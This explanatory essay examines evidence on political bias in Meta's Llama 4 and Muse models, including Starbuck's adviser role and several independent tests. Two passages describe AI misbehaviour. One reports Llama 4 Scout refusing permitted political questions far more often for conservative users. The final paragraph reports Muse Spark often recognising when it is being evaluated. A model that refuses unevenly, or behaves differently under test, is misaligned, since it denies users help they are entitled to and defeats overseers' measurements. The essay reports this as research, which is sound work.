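Starbuck's critics objected more to Meta's choice of him as adviser than to its taking outside advice. GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ publication, reports in *Meta AI appoints right-wing influencer Robby Starbuck as bias advisor* that he has described diversity policies as "a war on men" and the display of Pride flags as "grooming and indoctrination". GCN says a documentary he made with his wife alleges without evidence that exposure to certain chemicals causes children to identify as LGBTQ+. The Advocate adds that he got companies to end diversity programmes by threatening to organise boycotts. In *Meta Put a Climate Change Denier in Charge of Fighting AI Bias*, Noakes also objects to the choice on climate science grounds.

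"In charge" overstates what is known about Starbuck's job, since the settlement made him a consultant, but the objection has merit. He has campaigned on several of the questions on which a chatbot is supposed to be balanced, and he sees his role as speaking for conservatives. His record matters most on factual questions. Someone who promotes a discredited theory about chemicals and sexuality is badly placed to judge whether a model should present that theory as one side of a debate. His record matters less for hallucinations, where he has first-hand experience and the remedy is the same for everybody.

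The best defense of Meta is that an adviser does not have to be neutral. Companies and governments often consult advocates because advocates notice what others overlook, and then weigh what they hear. On this view, Starbuck is one voice among many, and a progressive campaigner in the same position would be no more impartial. His statement on X after the settlement, which promised conservatives "an unshakeable voice at the table", fits the role of an advocate.

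Consulting Starbuck only works if Meta also consults other people. CNN asked Meta whether it worked with other such advisers and whether it was paying Starbuck, and a spokesperson declined to comment on either. Meta may well consult civil rights groups, political scientists or progressive activists about its models, but outsiders cannot tell whether Starbuck balances other advice or is the only campaigner Meta listens to on political bias. Meta could address much of the objection by publishing a list of the people and groups it consults.

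### The argument in December 2026

Twenty months after Meta announced its correction, the Trump administration was still making the complaint that Meta had set out to address. Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, shortly after the Republicans' midterm defeat (Zimmermann, 2026, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*). According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that the creators of "virtually every powerful SI model" were extremely progressive and extremely secular, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Without accountability to the public, he said, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat".

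Vance's only example concerned Claude, Anthropic's model, which he said had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Without the homeowner's instructions, it is impossible to tell whether politics, a privacy rule or a mistake was responsible. The exception he made is more revealing for Meta, because he did not mention the company, which may have hoped that Llama 4 and Starbuck would earn it a reputation for balance within the administration.

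Meta blamed the bias on text from the internet, while Vance blamed the beliefs of the people who build the models. Four days later, in the *New Republic* article *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) replied that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Reporting on Grok, Musk's chatbot, gives that charge some basis. Fortune (2025) reported that a change to Grok's instructions told it to assume that some information from the media was biased, and that users then noticed a shift to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) summarises *New York Times* tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, and to the left on about a third.

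Yet *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports that when *The Washington Post* tested several chatbots in 2026, all of them leaned left, including Grok. This complicates Vance's explanation, because Grok's owner had openly wanted a less "woke" chatbot. The politics of developers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Meta's appeal to training data looks somewhat stronger. Molloy's worry remains, however, because xAI still moved many of Grok's answers in the direction its owner preferred.

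## Whether tests show Llama 4 to be balanced

The most detailed public test of Llama 4's political balance comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Meta. In November 2025, Anthropic found Llama 4 much less even-handed than five other models. The published results do not show which side Llama 4 favoured. Anthropic also did not test Llama 3.3, so Meta could still be right that the newer model was an improvement.

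Meta's premise that leading models leaned left has broader support, although the lean looks larger or smaller depending on how researchers measure it.

### The evidence that models leaned left

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 people in the United States to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because Democrats have less reason to complain about a left-wing slant.

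People saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left slant, although the company advertises them as unbiased. Harrison gives no figure for Meta, but Meta claims that Llama 4 leaned about as often as xAI's Grok. If Americans saw Grok as left-leaning, matching it would not make Llama 4 neutral.

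People may see a correct answer as slanted, and Hall acknowledges that facts and principles sometimes have to outweigh perceptions. The researchers also found that prompting a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased and of higher quality, so a developer can reduce perceived slant without retraining.

In 2025, Brookings researchers instead used political quizzes, giving seven chatbots, including Llama, the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question three times and used the most common answer. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left, and only Grok had clearly moved right since earlier testing. Brookings does not say which version of Llama it tested, but it was probably Llama 4. If so, Meta's changes had not removed the lean on these quizzes. However, the method is artificial because the researchers told the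 chatbots to pick one of the listed answers and repeated the instruction up to five times if they declined, which few ordinary users would do.

Even Grok's position depended on the quiz. It moved right on the Political Compass but was an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a larger discrepancy in Switzerland. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a service that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. All 66 models were to the left of the parliament's centre.

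Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026, using the short summaries in the government's booklets. Eight models, including Llama 4 Maverick, gave usable results. On the questionnaire, these models had generally agreed more with parties on the left. On the referendums, their agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, but their agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6, and most of the models now agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote caused some of the drop but would not explain the shift towards the centre.

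One explanation is that a model may endorse a progressive principle but reject a specific bill that has costs. Grok and Mistral voted against most proposals from both the left and the right, which suggests caution about change more than centrist views. Llama 4 Maverick's votes changed so much with the language that it is hard to assign the model a political position. It gave the same answer in all four national languages on only 58.3% of the proposals, and it voted yes on 65% of them in German but 94% in Italian.

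Meta blamed the lean on internet text, but Barmettler considers post-training the leading candidate, partly because Chinese and Western models gave such similar answers. That argument is weak, since developers in both places may train on much of the same web text. Barmettler's better reason is that earlier research found that models start near the political centre and move left during post-training. If so, developers introduced much of the lean themselves, whether or not they meant to.

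This account fits an older result from 2023, when Shangbin Feng and colleagues placed Meta's first Llama furthest towards the authoritarian right of the models they tested. Meta had released it without the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. The result has little bearing on Llama 4, but it is an exception to Meta's statement that leading models had historically leaned left.

### Anthropic's paired requests

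Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models on 1,350 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

Each model answered every request separately, with no follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded the answers. It scored even-handedness by checking whether both answers were helpful and whether they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other would score poorly. The grader also recorded how often the answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

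| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | xAI's | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Anthropic's | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | None | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
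| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Meta's | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The even-handedness score appears to be the share of pairs that passed. If so, Llama 4 failed about 460 of the 1,350 pairs, GPT-5 about 150 and Gemini about 40.

Refusals explain only part of Llama 4's result. It refused 9% of requests, which could affect at most 18% of the pairs, but it failed 34%. So in at least 16% of the pairs, or roughly 200, it answered both requests and still failed. Meta's two refusal figures do not count these failures.

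Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about as often as Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both of those models were far more even-handed. A model can acknowledge opposing views often but do so mostly in essays for one side.

### How much weight the result can bear

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It has trained its Claude models for political even-handedness since early 2024, so it was testing competitors on a quality it had defined and worked on. It also ran Claude with a system prompt containing instructions to give the best case for most viewpoints and to represent multiple perspectives where there is no consensus. Meta's suggested prompt instructs Llama 4 not to refuse political requests but does not instruct it to treat opposed requests equally. The prompts may therefore explain some of the gap between Claude and Llama 4, but they cannot explain the whole pattern, because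 Gemini and GPT-5 did much better than Llama 4 with no system prompt.

In Anthropic's favour, it ranked two competitors slightly above its own models and published the requests and grading instructions so others can repeat the test. It also checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

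The two AI graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff examined the disagreements from a sample of 250 prompts. They found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. Claude graded these pairs as failing. Anthropic also could not set the two graders to exactly the same strictness, because it could read Claude's confidence in each grade but had only GPT-5's written verdicts.

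Claude's stricter grading fits Anthropic's definition better, because someone who asks for an essay and gets a remark about the topic's complexity has not received the same help as someone who gets the essay. But the size of Llama 4's deficit depends partly on how harshly the grader scores evasive or uneven answers, so 66% is best read as one grader's estimate.

A low score also does not establish partisanship, because Llama 4 may have been less consistent than the other models, writing a strong essay one time and a weak one the next regardless of the side. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of which side got the better answers. If most of the 460 or so failures favoured progressive requests, Llama 4 still leaned left, whereas if most favoured conservative ones, Meta had overcorrected. An even split would point to inconsistency. Because the requests are public, a researcher could settle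 this by rerunning them and having the grader record which answer in each pair was better.

The test also doesn't show whether Llama 4 improved on Llama 3.3, which might have scored 50% or 80% on the same requests. Meta's comparison with Grok is equally hard to check. xAI released Grok 4 after the Llama 4 announcement, so Meta must have compared Llama 4 with an earlier version.

Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, while Meta reported less than 2%, but the two companies used different prompts. Some of Anthropic's were requests for jokes or for the model's own opinion, which a model may decline more readily than a factual question about the same topic. Meta has not published its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how many were of this kind. Anthropic's result does show that Meta's figure does not hold for political requests in general. Llama 4 refused more often than any other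 model in Anthropic's test, even with Meta's system prompt.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Another measurement falls between the two. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave several models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, each after a short description of an invented user. The 2,700 descriptions varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, refused 7.8% of these prompts on the first attempt. This rate is not directly comparable with Meta's or Anthropic's either, because the prompts required the model to give its own view on a five-point scale, which some developers would want it to refuse to do.

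More importantly, Scout refused the same questions at different rates depending on the user's described ideology: 13.5% for conservatives, 7.0% for ideologically neutral users and 3.1% for liberals. The gap between conservatives and liberals appeared on every topic. This supports the conservative complaint more directly than Anthropic's score does, because it shows which side Scout refused more often. Meta's figure of under 1% for unequal refusals probably does not cover this gap, since Meta described comparing topics or viewpoints and did not mention different users.

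People rarely begin a conversation by listing their demographic details, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also had a gap, refusing 25.5% of the time for conservatives and 16.2% for liberals. But most of the other models with downloadable weights refused less than 1% of the time, so a developer can avoid most such refusals.

An older and much smaller Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 29.7% of the prompts, including 34.6% for conservatives and 21.2% for liberals. Llama 4 refused far less often but less evenly, with a ratio of conservative to liberal refusal rates of 4.4, up from 1.6. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that the difference in size makes it impossible to attribute changes between these two models to the newer generation.

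The study also gives reason to doubt any single figure for political lean. When Scout did answer, its position differed by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale between liberal and conservative users, and each side got answers closer to its own views. Wording had a similar effect. Switching between terms that each side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", moved Scout's multiple-choice answers by an average of 1.27 points. All ten models in the wording experiment shifted in the same way. A developer could therefore get quite different rates of lean from the same model by rewriting the questions, so it is a serious gap that Meta has not published its prompts.

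### Starbuck's influence and Meta's newer models

Tests of Llama 4's weights cannot measure Starbuck's influence, because Meta released the weights before it appointed him and released weights do not change. This applies even to Anthropic's test, which took place three months after his appointment. His advice could affect only later models or Meta AI's instructions and filters, which Meta can change at any time.

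Meta AI began moving to Muse Spark in April 2026. On September 2, Meta announced a newer version for its coding product, Muse Code, and for outside developers (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). In October, it launched Muse Wonder, also through Muse Code and the developer service. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as a model for AI agents, systems that carry out longer tasks for a user. It is unclear whether either newer model has replaced the original Muse Spark in Meta AI.

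No known figures support Meta's claim that Muse Spark is among the best models at avoiding ideological bias. In its safety report, Meta wrote that it would not provide quantitative results for its content safety tests, and it discussed only self-harm and violent crime as examples.

The closest thing to a political test in that report measures how well Muse Spark predicts which answers people in five countries prefer, given their demographic details and some of their earlier choices. Its predictions were correct about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A high score on this test of personalisation would not be evidence of balance, because a model that is good at giving people the answers they prefer could tell conservatives and liberals different things, as Llama 4 Scout did.

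No outside test of political bias in a Muse model appears to have been published either. Researchers could run Anthropic's paired requests through Meta's developer service, but this would not test Meta AI, which adds instructions and filters to the model. They would also have to allow for the model recognising the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising evaluations more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own tests, the model's output raised the possibility that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found evidence that this affected behaviour in only 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned politics. New, unpublished pairs of requests would be a safer basis for judging Muse Spark than Anthropic's public ones.
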